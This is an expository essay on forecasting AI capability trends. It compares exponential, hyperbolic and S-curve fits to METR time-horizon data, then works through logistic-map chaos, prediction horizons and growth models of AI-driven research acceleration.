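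### How long a trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that every exponential ends but objects to assuming that it is ending now. He ranks premature S-curves and puts the Pennsylvania team's first, because the next model released after their analysis landed well off their curve. Official solar power forecasts are second, because they showed installations leveling off year after year while installations kept growing. United Nations birth rate projections are third, because they repeatedly showed falling rates leveling off while the rates kept falling.

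Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. In his counterexample, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer and an economist could have predicted this from the mechanism behind the record, and he thinks understanding the mechanism is the best way to forecast any trend.

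For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be in any part of the process's life. If it has lasted $a$ years, the chance that it ends within the next $x$ years is then

$$P = \frac{x}{a+x}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so $a$ is seven years. Under this formula, the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. He describes seven years as the average, but it is the median, and the average is infinite. The formula assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, and he admits he doesn't know what that would mean for AI.

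The law's forecast depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander himself says the relevant time is how long ago the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found such a change when reasoning models arrived in 2024, about two years before he wrote. With $a$ equal to two, the chance of another change within two years rises from 22% to 50%.

People are also probably not observing AI from a random moment, because they started to study the trend closely once it had become steep and important. That moment could be early or late in the trend's life. Lindy's law also doesn't indicate whether a trend will end by slowing down or by speeding up. The law is a fair reply to someone who predicts an imminent plateau without any reason, but it is weak grounds for expecting seven more years at the same rate.

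### The case for a hyperbola

In August 2025, METR added GPT-5 to its chart. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, then fitted a family of hyperbolas to the data:

$$A(t) = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^s}$$

A larger $s$ makes the curve bend more gradually and reach infinity later. The fitted horizon becomes infinite in November 2025 with $s=1$, in May 2026 with $s=2$, and in November 2026 with $s=3$. The contributor reported that even the $s=1$ fit had a third of the exponential fit's squared error, and argued for shorter timelines.

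Another contributor read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors of both on the horizons. When he fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error fell from 1.29 to 0.107. The hyperbola with $s=2$ had an error of 0.209, and it also did worse than the exponential when he fitted both to logarithms. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post. The same mismatch of scales gave the S-curve its advantage six months later, though in that case it made growth look slower than exponential rather than faster. The November and May dates have since passed, and horizons are still finite.

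Even in the original results, the hyperbola that fit best was the one most like METR's exponential. The error kept falling as $s$ increased, all the way up to 40. The curve's growth rate is $s/(t^*-t)$, which hardly changes over a few years when $s$ is large and $t^*$ is far away, so the curve is nearly exponential. Each extra unit of $s$ made $t^*$, the date when the curve reaches infinity, about six and a half months later. This corresponds to an exponential with a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to METR's own figure of 131 days for models since 2023.

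A better argument for a hyperbola uses a different measure of the time horizon. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's creator defended fitting a hyperbola to it, partly because the hyperbola scored better on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra constants. He thinks growth in METR's own horizons is probably exponential.

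The two claims are compatible. If success rates fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and fall faster for an AI than for people, the two lines cross at some length. As the AI's line becomes less steep, the crossing moves to longer tasks, and it goes to infinity when the lines are parallel. The AI is then ahead of people at every length, but its chance of success on any given task has risen only slightly. An infinite value of this measure would mark the date when AI overtakes METR's testers, even though nothing about the AI had become infinite. The date is also no more reliable than the human success rates, which METR gives little weight.

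### Tests on later results

Scoring a curve on the data used to fit it favours curves with more constants. In an April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI avoided this by fitting eight curves to the early part of the record for each of four measures and scoring them on the results that followed. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing which models to include and checked whether dropping a single point would change the winner.

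Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest did best on three of the four measures, but on each of these, several accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have used the two-line description, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit the second line to. The results also don't show whether a ceiling is near, because the eight candidates included no S-curve. The smooth curves among them were all either straight or accelerating, and the fastest was a hyperbola.

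*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), a reanalysis by the statistician Jonas Moss, replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model. The model estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI and the trend in ability together, so that uncertainty about each carries over to the others. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth of the horizon. Moss tried four trends: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve, which has a ceiling.

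He estimated how well each of the four models would predict observations left out of the fit, scoring each by the sum of the logarithms of its predicted probabilities. The scores were within about 6 points of one another, and within about 3 when he added METR's older data. He judged these differences too small to choose between the models. The dates below are the mean dates at which the horizon at 50% success reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

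| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

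Some forecasters use a 125-year horizon as a threshold for fully automated programming. The three trends without a ceiling differ by ten months on the first milestone and by two and a half years on the second. The S-curve fits the past about equally well but predicts that neither milestone will happen.

Moss also fitted a curve with a singularity. His estimate of its date matched his prior assumptions, so the data contributed nothing. METR's record neither supports a singularity nor excludes a distant one, which is a more careful conclusion than either side reached in the argument over hyperbolas. The power-law fit showed accelerating growth, with no support for growth slower than exponential. But it used a single curvature for the whole period, and the change of pace around 2024 could have biased it toward acceleration.

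The dates also depend on the required success rate. Moss distinguished between the horizon for a task of average difficulty for its length and the horizon for a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The two are the same at 50% success, but at 80% the second is much shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the success rate. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 under the first definition and in October 2030 under the second. That 20-month gap is longer than the 12 months between the straight line and the quadratic under the first definition.

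Moss concluded that METR had overstated its 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found values twice as high as METR's, probably because he treated guessed task lengths separately from measured ones. The disagreement is mainly about the level of the horizon, and Moss calculated that it moves his forecasts by only about a year.

### What the scale does to the shape

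The fits so far use human working time as the measure of a task's difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of this time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026 and estimated the conversion from human time to difficulty as a flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs in the data. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one.

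So an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at a task of any given length. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scores they used, and much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore be a plot of ability labelled in hours. The labels are roughly right for now because the relationship between ability and the logarithm of task length is roughly linear over most of the range. Nobody knows whether this holds for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If longer tasks again require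 little additional ability, horizons will shoot up with little change in ability, but if they require much more, horizons will seem to stall.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the same difficulty for models of growth, since it is unclear whether $A$ should stand for intelligence or for the computational efficiency of that intelligence, and there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Chess has an accepted scale, the Elo rating, but the shape of progress still depends on whether one plots ratings or odds of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Suppose a chess program gains 400 points every decade, roughly what the best programs managed over the long run. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow tenfold every decade, which is exponential. In the growth law $dA/dt = kA^q$,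 the same games therefore give a returns exponent $q$ of 0 if $A$ is the rating and 1 if $A$ is the odds.

Whether a curve has an inflection also depends on the scale of the axis. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues has one in June 2025 when plotted in minutes. The logarithm of the same curve has none, because the curve's growth rate falls from the start and has halved by that date. The claim that progress passed its inflection in June 2025 can therefore apply only to progress measured in minutes.

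Ceilings and singularities depend less on the choice of scale. A quantity that levels off in minutes also levels off in log minutes, and one that reaches infinity at $t^*$ has a logarithm that reaches infinity on the same date. The exceptions are conversions that go to infinity at an ordinary level of ability, as the horizon relative to human testers does, or that keep every value below a maximum, as a percentage score does. The date at which an AI passes a particular level doesn't depend on the scale. Moss's forecast for a one-month horizon would give the same date on an axis in hours, doublings or points of ability, so forecasts of such dates can be compared even when forecasters disagree about whether growth is exponential.

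## Iterated maps and their steady, periodic and chaotic regimes

When the growth law behind the S-curve runs in discrete steps, a single step can carry $A$ over the ceiling, and what happens after that depends on how fast $A$ was growing. The simplest iterated map that does this is the discrete logistic map,

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + gA_n\left(1 - \frac{A_n}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $g$ is the growth per step while $A$ is still far below it. With $g$ at 0.5, a small $A$ grows by about 50% a step. The bracket is the S-curve's brake. Above $K$ it turns negative, so $A$ falls after an overshoot. The size of the brake depends only on the value of $A$ at the start of the step, however far $A$ moves during the step.

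### Stability of the ceiling

At $A = K$ the map returns the same value, so a process that sits exactly at the ceiling stays there. To see whether it comes back after a small disturbance, write $A_n = K + e_n$, where $e_n$ is the gap. Substituting this into the map gives

$$e_{n+1} = (1-g)\,e_n - \frac{g}{K}\,e_n^2$$

When the gap is small, the squared term hardly matters, and each step multiplies the gap by about $1-g$, the slope of the map at the ceiling. The gap shrinks if this slope is between −1 and 1, that is, if $g$ is between 0 and 2.

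For $g$ below 1 the slope is positive, so $A$ stays on the same side of the ceiling and approaches it smoothly. At $g = 1$ the slope is zero and only the squared term remains, so a gap of 10% of the ceiling becomes 1% and then 0.01%. For $g$ between 1 and 2 the slope is negative, so $A$ swings from one side of the ceiling to the other, and each swing is smaller than the last. Above 2 the swings grow until the squared term limits them.

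The table follows four growth rates from a start of 50, with a ceiling of 100.

| Step | $g=0.5$ | $g=1.5$ | $g=2.3$ | $g=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 107.5 | 125 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 103.9 | 89.0 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 111.6 | 95.7 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 101.0 | 81.9 | 108.0 |
| 5 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 116.0 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 97.3 | 100.3 | 73.3 | 126.3 |
| Long run | 100 | 100 | 69 and 118 in turn | never repeats |

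### From cycles to chaos

The column for $g = 2.3$ ends in a two-step cycle. May (1975), in *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations*, found its two values by asking which $A$ the map returns to after two steps instead of one:

$$A = \frac{K}{2g}\left(g + 2 \pm \sqrt{g^2 - 4}\right)$$

The square root is real only for $g$ above 2, so the cycle appears just as the ceiling becomes unstable. Each pass through the cycle multiplies a small disturbance by the slopes at its two values. The product of these slopes is $5 - g^2$, which falls from 1 at $g = 2$ to −1 at $g = \sqrt{6}$, about 2.449. Above that, disturbances to the two-value cycle grow, and $A$ settles into a cycle of four values. The cycle doubles in the same way to eight values, then sixteen, and so on. Each cycle length holds over a range of $g$ nearly five times shorter than the one before it, so infinitely many doublings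 fit below 2.570.

| $g$ | Regime |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | steady: smooth approach to the ceiling |
| 1 to 2 | steady: damped oscillation around the ceiling |
| 2 to 2.449 | periodic: two values |
| 2.449 to 2.544 | periodic: four values |
| 2.544 to 2.570 | periodic: 8, 16, 32 and so on |
| 2.570 to 3 | chaotic, with periodic windows |
| above 3 | unbounded: almost every start leads to a negative $A$ that falls without limit |

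The chaotic range contains windows, short intervals of $g$ where a stable cycle returns. The widest window begins at $g = \sqrt{8}$ (about 2.828) with a cycle of three values. As $g$ increases, that cycle doubles to 6, 12, 24 values and so on, and the doublings end near $g = 2.850$.

In "Period Three Implies Chaos", Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that if a continuous map of one variable has a three-step cycle, it also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting values never settle into any cycle. Inside the window, however, nearly every starting value converges to the stable three-step cycle. A process would have to begin on exactly the right number to follow one of the other cycles, so the theorem doesn't mean that anyone would observe chaos.

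Most textbooks use a tidier version of the map. Setting $x = gA/\big((1+g)K\big)$ turns it into

$$x_{n+1} = \mu x_n(1 - x_n), \qquad \mu = 1 + g$$

where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and every threshold is one higher, so chaos begins at $\mu \approx 3.570$. The ecologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, made this form famous. His main examples were insects that breed once a year and die before their young hatch, which gives the population natural steps. He pointed out that erratic counts from year to year need not come from bad weather or bad sampling, because a fixed rule without any randomness can produce them.

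May also listed the windows' widths. Those based on cycles of three to six values take up about 0.034 of the 0.430 between the onset of chaos and $\mu = 4$, or 8%. He believed that narrower windows filled practically all of the rest, which would have left chaos only at isolated values. Mathematicians have since shown that chaotic values make up a nonzero share of the range. But *On the Dynamics of Complex Quadratic Families* (2020), which reviews these results for a rescaled version of the map, also notes that there are values with a stable cycle arbitrarily close to any chaotic value.

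Many other maps with a single hump, where a low value leads to a higher one and a very high value to a low one, go through the same sequence of regimes as the hump gets steeper. May's 1975 paper also covers one that multiplies $A$ by $e^{r(1-A/K)}$ at each step, so $A$ can never become negative. The ceiling $K$ becomes unstable at $r = 2$, a four-step cycle begins at 2.526, and chaos begins at 2.692.

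Maps that can produce chaos often don't at realistic growth rates. May reported fits of a similar map to 24 wild and four laboratory populations. Most of the wild populations fell in the steady regime, while the laboratory ones tended to oscillate or be chaotic, perhaps because laboratories remove many natural causes of death. He considered the result tentative, since no wild species lives alone and reducing its surroundings to two constants may distort the dynamics.

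### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the rule exactly but has a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting value. Each step multiplies the error by the slope of the map at the current point, so after $N$ steps

$$|\delta_N| \approx |\delta_0| \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} |f'(x_i)|$$

The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of those slopes:

$$\lambda = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ln|f'(x_i)|$$

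While an error is small, it scales on average as $e^{\lambda N}$. In the steady regime, $\lambda$ is $\ln|1-g|$. At $g = 1.5$ that is −0.69, so each step halves the error and an inaccurate starting measurement soon stops mattering. At $g = 3$ (equivalent to $\mu = 4$), $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or +0.69, so the error doubles with each step on average.

A positive exponent indicates chaos only when the process also stays within bounds, because a growing error then becomes as large as the whole range of possible values. The rule "multiply by 1.5 each year" has an exponent of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, but it isn't chaotic because its values grow without limit. Two different starting values move apart exponentially, but their ratio never changes, so a 1% error today is still a 1% error in twenty years.

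The prediction horizon follows directly. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast remains useful until $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$ reaches $\Delta$, and solving for $T$ gives the formula in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues' *Predictability*:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Take the map at $\mu = 4$ and suppose that the true start is 0.300 but the forecaster measures 0.301.

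| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

Over eight steps the difference grows by a factor of 271, close to the 256 that eight doublings would give. If the tolerated error is 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of $\ln 100/\ln 2$, or 6.6 steps, and the difference passes 0.1 at step 7. If the forecaster measures a thousand times more accurately and starts from 0.300001, the formula adds $\ln 1000/\ln 2$, or about 10 steps, to the horizon. In the actual calculation the difference first passes 0.1 at step 18, so the thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by 11 steps.

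Because the horizon grows only logarithmically with precision, added precision extends it little. The exponent $\lambda$ matters far more, since halving it would double the horizon. Elsewhere in the chaotic range, $\lambda$ is smaller than at $\mu = 4$, so forecasts reach further. The formula gives the horizon in steps rather than years. Seven steps take seven years for an insect that breeds annually, and much less time for a process with a shorter cycle.

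AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses pinball to show that intelligence can't overcome this limit. In its example, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. Because the disks are curved, every bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about five. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, therefore exceeds the radius of a disk after 12 bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can, but it would face the same 12-bounce limit. Good pinball players score by keeping the ball away from the disks, on ramps where they can predict its path.

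The horizon formula describes typical behaviour over long times and for very small errors, as Boffetta and colleagues stress, and a particular forecast can do better or worse. In the table, the difference shrank between steps 2 and 3 because the map is nearly flat around 0.5. Starts of 0.500 and 0.501 stay within 0.1 of each other for eight steps, compared with six for 0.300 and 0.301. The predictability of daily weather also varies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, puts the average at around two weeks but notes that it is sometimes longer or shorter, depending on the state of the atmosphere.

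Palmer also describes a more severe limit, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969. In the logistic map, each halving of the initial error adds about one step to the horizon, and a forecaster can gain any number of steps this way. In a turbulent fluid, errors may grow faster in smaller eddies. If a weather model can forecast seven days ahead, halving its grid spacing might add 3.5 days, halving it again 1.75 days, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 14 days. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow have this property. A one-variable map can't have it, because a small enough initial error stays small over any fixed number of steps.

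### A formula for a chaotic path

Chaos can look like the absence of a formula, but the map at $\mu = 4$ has one. Poulin and Touchette (2008), in *On a generalization of the logistic map*, derive it in a few lines. Write $x_n = \sin^2\theta_n$. Then

$$x_{n+1} = 4\sin^2\theta_n\cos^2\theta_n = \sin^2(2\theta_n)$$

so each step simply doubles the angle, and after $n$ steps

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\big(2^n\theta_0\big), \qquad \theta_0 = \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}$$

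This gives the value at step 50 without the 49 values in between, but it doesn't make that value any easier to predict, because the factor $2^n$ also multiplies the error in $\theta_0$. Once the error in the angle is comparable to half a turn, the sine could be anything. Poulin and Touchette also describe the process in binary, where each step deletes the leading digit of $\theta_0/\pi$ and moves the others up. A measurement accurate to 20 binary digits has none left after 20 steps, so the later values depend entirely on digits that nobody measured.

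Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, turned this into a proof. If a computer holds the start to $m$ decimal digits and the user wants $k$ correct digits in the answer, the formula is reliable for

$$T = (m-k)\log_2 10 \approx 3.32\,(m-k)$$

steps. Computing the map one step at a time gives practically the same horizon of about 3.3 steps per digit. With 16 digits, which is ordinary double precision, and three correct digits in the answer, that comes to 43 steps.

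A similar formula can also describe a perfectly predictable process. According to *A note on Verhulst's logistic equation and related logistic maps* (2009), exact solutions are known only for $\mu$ equal to −2, 2 and 4. At $\mu = 2$, the solution is

$$x_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - (1 - 2x_0)^{2^n}\Big)$$

This formula contains the same $2^n$, but as the exponent of a number between −1 and 1, so the term vanishes and every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to one half. Whether a forecast lasts depends on how errors grow, and having a formula that takes the date as its input does not determine that. *Solvable Chaos* gives families of other maps that have explicit solutions but still amplify errors in the starting value exponentially.

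The closed-form trends fitted to AI capability are predictable for a different reason, which is that neither an exponential nor an S-curve folds back on itself. A small error in the starting level or growth rate therefore stays proportionally small for a while and grows gradually. In the formula for $\mu = 4$, the angle grows exponentially, but the sine keeps folding it back into the range from 0 to 1.

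### Conditions under which chaos is impossible

Folding needs a map that goes down as well as up. Suppose $f$ only rises, so that a larger $A$ now always leads to a larger $A$ at the next step. If the first step raises $A$, then $A_1 > A_0$, so $f(A_1) > f(A_0)$. This means $A_2 > A_1$, and every later step raises $A$ too. If the first step lowers $A$, every later step lowers it. A sequence that keeps moving in one direction either settles at a value or grows without limit, so it can't cycle or be chaotic, however long the steps are.

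This argument does not apply to the logistic map, which has a peak at $A = K(1+g)/(2g)$. For $g$ up to 1, the peak is at or above the ceiling $K$, so the map rises all the way to $K$ and a trajectory that starts below $K$ never overshoots. For larger $g$, the peak is below the ceiling, and a higher current value can lead to a lower next value. This makes oscillation possible, but it persists only if the map falls steeply enough beyond the peak, and chaos requires an even steeper fall.

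A small change to the brake removes the peak. The 2009 note on Verhulst's equation examines a map in which the brake depends on the value at the end of the step:

$$A_{n+1} - A_n = gA_n\left(1 - \frac{A_{n+1}}{K}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad A_{n+1} = \frac{(1+g)A_n}{1 + gA_n/K}$$

This map only rises, and its values lie exactly on a continuous S-curve. Starting from 50, with $g = 3$ and a ceiling of 100, it gives 80, 94, 98.5 and 99.6, whereas the original map gave 125, 31, 96 and 108. Both maps have discrete steps, the same ceiling and the same growth at low levels, but they differ in the delay before the brake responds. May linked this to a general rule in engineering that a correction can destabilise a system if it arrives too late.

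In continuous time, without a delay, the logistic equation $dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)$ can't even oscillate. The rate of change depends only on the current level, so $A$ can't rise through a level at one time and fall through it at another. This holds for every equation of the form $dA/dt = f(A)$, including the growth law $dA/dt = kA^q$. Continuous models with two variables, such as predators and prey, can cycle but can't be chaotic, because their paths lie in a plane and can't cross. Chaos in continuous time takes at least three variables, according to May, which is the number in the weather model that Lorenz published in 1963. Two coupled variables that advance in steps can be chaotic even when the humps in their maps are less steep than a single-variable map would need.

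The step length in a discrete model therefore needs a justification in the process being modelled, such as a breeding season or a delay before a shortage takes effect. Simulating the continuous logistic equation by repeatedly adding $kA(1 - A/K)$ times a step length $h$ means running the discrete map with $g = kh$. With $k = 3$ per year and monthly steps, $g$ is 0.25 and the simulation follows the S-curve. With yearly steps, $g$ is 3 and the output is chaotic, although the equation isn't. Lorenz named this "computational chaos", and Angelidis and colleagues list several later studies of it. A model of technology that is chaotic only because its author chose yearly steps would have the same fault.

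### Averages that remain predictable

Beyond the prediction horizon a forecaster can still say how often the process will be in each part of its range. At $\mu = 4$, almost every start leads to the same long-run distribution, with density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$$

The process spends about 20% of its steps in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth, but only 6% in the middle tenth. In the original map at $g = 3$, $A$ is above the ceiling $K$ on exactly a third of all steps and averages two thirds of $K$. Someone who has measured the starting value to three digits can't say whether $A$ will be above $K$ at step 30, but can say that the probability is one in three.

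The average lies below the ceiling because of the fluctuations. Averaging both sides of the logistic map over a long run gives

$$\text{variance of } A = m(K - m)$$

where $m$ is the average of $A$. If $A$ doesn't fluctuate, $m$ equals $K$ (or zero). Otherwise $m$ must be lower than $K$. In the two-step cycle at $g = 2.3$ it is 93% of $K$, and at $g = 3$ it is 67%, so a process with a fixed ceiling can have a lower average level because it grows faster.

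May's exponential version behaves differently. The change in $\ln A$ at each step is $r(1 - A/K)$. Because $A$ stays within fixed bounds above zero, these changes must average zero over a long run, so the long-run average of $A$ is exactly $K$, however large the fluctuations. At high growth rates, $A$ has a few large peaks separated by long stretches close to zero, so $K$ correctly forecasts the average but is a poor guide to the value at any particular step.

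Long-run frequencies exist for almost every growth rate at which the logistic map stays bounded. Mikhail Lyubich's *Almost every real quadratic map is either regular or stochastic* proves that, except for a set of growth rates with total length zero, the map either has a stable cycle or spreads its values over a smooth distribution. Weather forecasters use the same idea over shorter periods. Palmer describes how they typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and report the share in which it rains. Relief agencies now send supplies before a storm if that share passes a threshold they set in advance.

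## Growth that feeds on itself when AI does AI research

Whereas the logistic map includes a term that slows growth, models of AI that does AI research mostly focus on feedback that speeds it up. AI systems help to write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors, and more capable successors may help more. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term to mean very different things. METR notes that some apply it to any feedback from AI capability to AI development, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI development without people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves it for a sequence of systems in which each can make a comparable improvement with less work than the last, or a larger one with the same resources. All of these depend on how much a rise in capability speeds up the next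 rise.

### Solving the growth law

In the growth law $dA/dt = kA^q$, that quantity is the returns exponent $q$. When $A$ rises by 1%, the speed of progress rises by about $q$%. Dividing both sides by $A^q$ and integrating gives, for any $q$ other than 1,

$$A(t) = \Big(A_0^{1-q} + (1-q)\,kt\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

For $q$ below 1, the bracket grows at a constant rate and $A$ rises roughly as a power of time. Growth is linear at $q = 0$ and quadratic at $q = 1/2$. At $q = 0.999$, $A$ eventually grows as the thousandth power of time, which every exponential still overtakes. At $q = 1$, the solution is the exponential $A_0e^{kt}$.

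For $q$ above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-q}}{k(q-1)}$$

and at that date $A$ is infinite. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that this date is also an upper limit for any process that grows at least as fast as the law. If the speed of progress rises no more than proportionally with $A$, and the factor in front stays bounded, they show that $A$ can't become infinite at a finite date.

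The dividing line is $q = 1$ because the percentage growth rate is $kA^{q-1}$, so each doubling of $A$ multiplies that rate by $2^{q-1}$. With $q = 1.5$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than 14 months. With $q = 0.5$, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

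### Duplicated effort, harder ideas and AI labour

Most recent estimates of $q$ start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. Economists use $\lambda$ for the exponent on labour, which is unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent. It is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number rarely doubles progress. The exponent $\beta$ is above zero because people find the easy ideas first.

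With a constant number of human researchers, the returns exponent is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so progress slows. Steady exponential progress requires a growing workforce. *From Grind to Grasp* cites evidence from many industries and firms that research effort has risen while its productivity has fallen. Progress can still accelerate in calendar time if effort grows faster than the difficulty of research.

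AI changes the equation because the technology supplies its own researchers. If $A$ is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and a fixed amount of compute $C$ runs AI researchers as good as people, the research workforce is $L = CA$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so $q = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, and growth is singular if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling $A$ makes ideas so much harder to find that a fixed workforce's percentage growth rate falls to 75% of what it was. A doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by $1.5 \times 0.75$, or 1.125, and $q$ is about 1.17. If harder ideas cut the rate to 60% instead, the product is 0.9, $q$ is 0.85, and the process fizzles out.

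In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the power law, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. For any rule $dA/dt = f(A)$, a small rise $dA$ takes the time $dA/f(A)$. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

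$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Growth is singular if this integral is finite and $f$ stays positive as $A$ increases. Ord calls the finite integral the blow-up condition. Exponential growth doesn't meet it, because the integral of $1/A$ grows without limit, but growth does meet it when $f$ is $A$ raised to any power above 1.

The function $A\ln A$ lies in between. If $dA/dt = A\ln A$ and $B = \ln A$, then $dB/dt$ is $(dA/dt)/A$, which equals $B$. So $B$ grows exponentially and

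$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

This is a double exponential. Starting from 2, $A$ is about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3, but it is finite at every date. $A$ could grow this way if it were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow possibility in continuous time, since a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would end it.

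The blow-up condition covers every level of $A$ up to infinity, so measurements over a finite range can't establish whether $A$ becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose $A$ grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, $A$ follows roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date, even though the first three months resemble the start of a hyperbola. A measured $q$ above 1 is evidence for an explosion only to the extent that the measured relationship continues at higher levels of $A$.

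### Generation time

A better AI takes time to build, and it can't help build the next one until it is finished. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI to the next. Differential equations leave it out because in them every improvement immediately speeds up the next.

If $A$ starts at 1, the equation $dA/dt = A^2$ has the solution $A = 1/(1-t)$, which grows to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. The corresponding step rule, $A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$, gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles at each step, so growth is doubly exponential. But $A$ is still finite at any date, because only finitely many steps of fixed length come before it and each adds a finite amount.

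This changes if the steps get shorter. In the table, the first generation takes a year. The dates in the last column apply if each later generation takes half as long as the one before.

| Generations completed | $A + A^2$ | $A + 1$ | Year, constant generation time | Year, halving generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
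| 4 | 1,806 | 5 | 4 | 1.875 |
| infinitely many | infinite | infinite | never | 2 |

If the first generation takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Both rules then reach infinity at year 2, even the one that only adds 1 per generation. If every generation takes the same time, neither rule reaches infinity in finite time.

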